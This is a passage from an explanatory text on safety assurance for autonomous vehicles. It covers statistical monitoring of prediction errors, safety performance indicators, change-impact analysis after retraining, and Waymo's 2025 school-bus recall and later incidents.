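A monitor can raise fewer false alarms if it looks for a pattern over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this to a car's predictions of where nearby vehicles will go. Seconds later, the car has measured where they went, so it can calculate the prediction errors without human labels.

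CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method for finding a change in such a series. Suppose 10% of predictions have large errors in familiar conditions and 30% do after a change. Each large error adds ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10, to a running total. Each small error subtracts ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, but the total never goes below zero. In familiar conditions the total stays low, and after the change it rises by an average of about 0.15 per prediction.

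With an alarm threshold of 7, the method would detect the change after about 46 predictions, or under five seconds at ten predictions a second. But it guarantees an average of only about 1,100 (e⁷) predictions between false alarms, or less than two minutes. Raising the threshold to 14 doubles the delay to about nine seconds and extends the guaranteed average to 1.2 million predictions, or 33 hours. The calculation assumes independent errors, so false alarms would probably be more frequent on the road.

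An object that the detector misses completely is harder to monitor, because the car gets no later measurement to compare. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the internal features of a lidar detector over several frames, since these may change gradually as an object becomes hidden. On a public driving dataset, this distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used a single frame.

### Assurance after release

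Because monitors miss some changes, developers also have to check whether their safety case is still valid. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold puts that claim in doubt.

Suppose a safety case claims that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus in at most one in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet then records three such passes in 1,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false, because a car that met it would make three or more illegal passes in that many encounters only about 0.015% of the time. The developers can act on this before anyone is hurt, whereas they couldn't detect the problem from the crash rate until a crash had happened.

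Indicators can also cover the assumptions about the ODD. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.1% otherwise, and the developers assumed that 2% of driving would be in heavy rain, they would expect a miss rate of 0.118%. If the logs show that the figure is 5%, the expected miss rate rises to 0.145%. This comparison works only for conditions that the car records. People can find other conditions by reviewing a random sample of scenes. If one scene in 1,000 contains a new kind of object, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

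When developers change the system, they use change-impact analysis to decide which evidence is still valid. They trace the change through the design and the safety case to find every claim that depends on the changed part. A small edit to conventional software may affect only a few functions, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, so any earlier result may change.

A better average score doesn't rule out new errors. Suppose the old version of a detector fails on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 190. The new version might have corrected 80 of the old failures and introduced 70 new ones. If most of the new failures are on images of children, the update has made the car more dangerous.

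The following table gives a reasonable starting point for common updates.

| Update | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy of an unchanged table | Sweep, stored corrections, proofs between grid points, timing | Simulations of the table itself |
| New table | All of the above, plus simulated encounters | Tests of the checking tools |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Accuracy and robustness tests, tests with the planner, failures shared with the guard | Hazard analysis, requirements, test images not used for corrections |
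| New prediction or planning software | Driving scenarios for every feature that uses its output | Tests of the unchanged detector |
| New city | Samples of local scenes, frequencies of conditions, local traffic rules | Proofs about the unchanged software |

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless vehicles because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

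Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later identified the first such event, on 22 September. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

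By Waymo's account, the fault was in how prediction and planning interacted. The cars had detected the buses, since they were yielding to them, and Waymo did not attribute the fault to any change in the buses or the law. The explanation in the report is the manufacturer's, not a finding by the regulator.

According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release that triggered the fault. That long record of safe driving therefore could not have revealed the fault, and repeating the perception system's tests would not have found it either. The developers needed to trace the new predictions to every feature that used them, including the old one for priority vehicles, and then test the predictions and that feature together around school buses.

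The incidents continued after the correction. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them after every car had received the correction. In early December, the district had provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A test of that size can find a common fault but cannot show that a rare one is gone. By the zero-failure rule, showing that cars illegally pass buses in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 independent encounters without an illegal pass.

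At least one later incident happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software's uncertainty about the signals may point to a weakness in perception, but a person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

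Perception may have contributed to other incidents. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, according to Waymo, the car in an earlier event had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations do not capture every incident, and the 22 September event did not lead to one.

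Two other Waymo recalls show why retesting perception alone is not enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered motorway construction zones at speed, and attributes this to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

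### How much earlier evidence to reuse

Developers could test how far they can trust change-impact analysis on their own releases. Before each release, they would record which earlier results they intended to reuse, then repeat all the tests anyway. If the new version failed a test that the analysis had marked as safe to skip, the analysis would have missed a harmful change. Incidents in the following months should count too, because the tests may miss the same problems as the analysis. About 60 releases without a miss would support a claim that the analysis overlooks a harmful change in fewer than one release in 20. At one release every two weeks, that would take more than two years, and the result might not apply to a team that worked differently.

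Developers would need a separate trial with a frozen model to test whether the evidence holds when inputs change, like the field trials suggested earlier for the pedestrian specification and the drone. They would use the old error rate for each condition and the logged frequencies of those conditions to predict the overall error rate in a new season or city, then compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the predictions were accurate in several places and seasons, developers could keep the old error rates and update only the frequencies. If the error rate in rain differed from one city to the next, they would have to measure it again in each city before relying on it.
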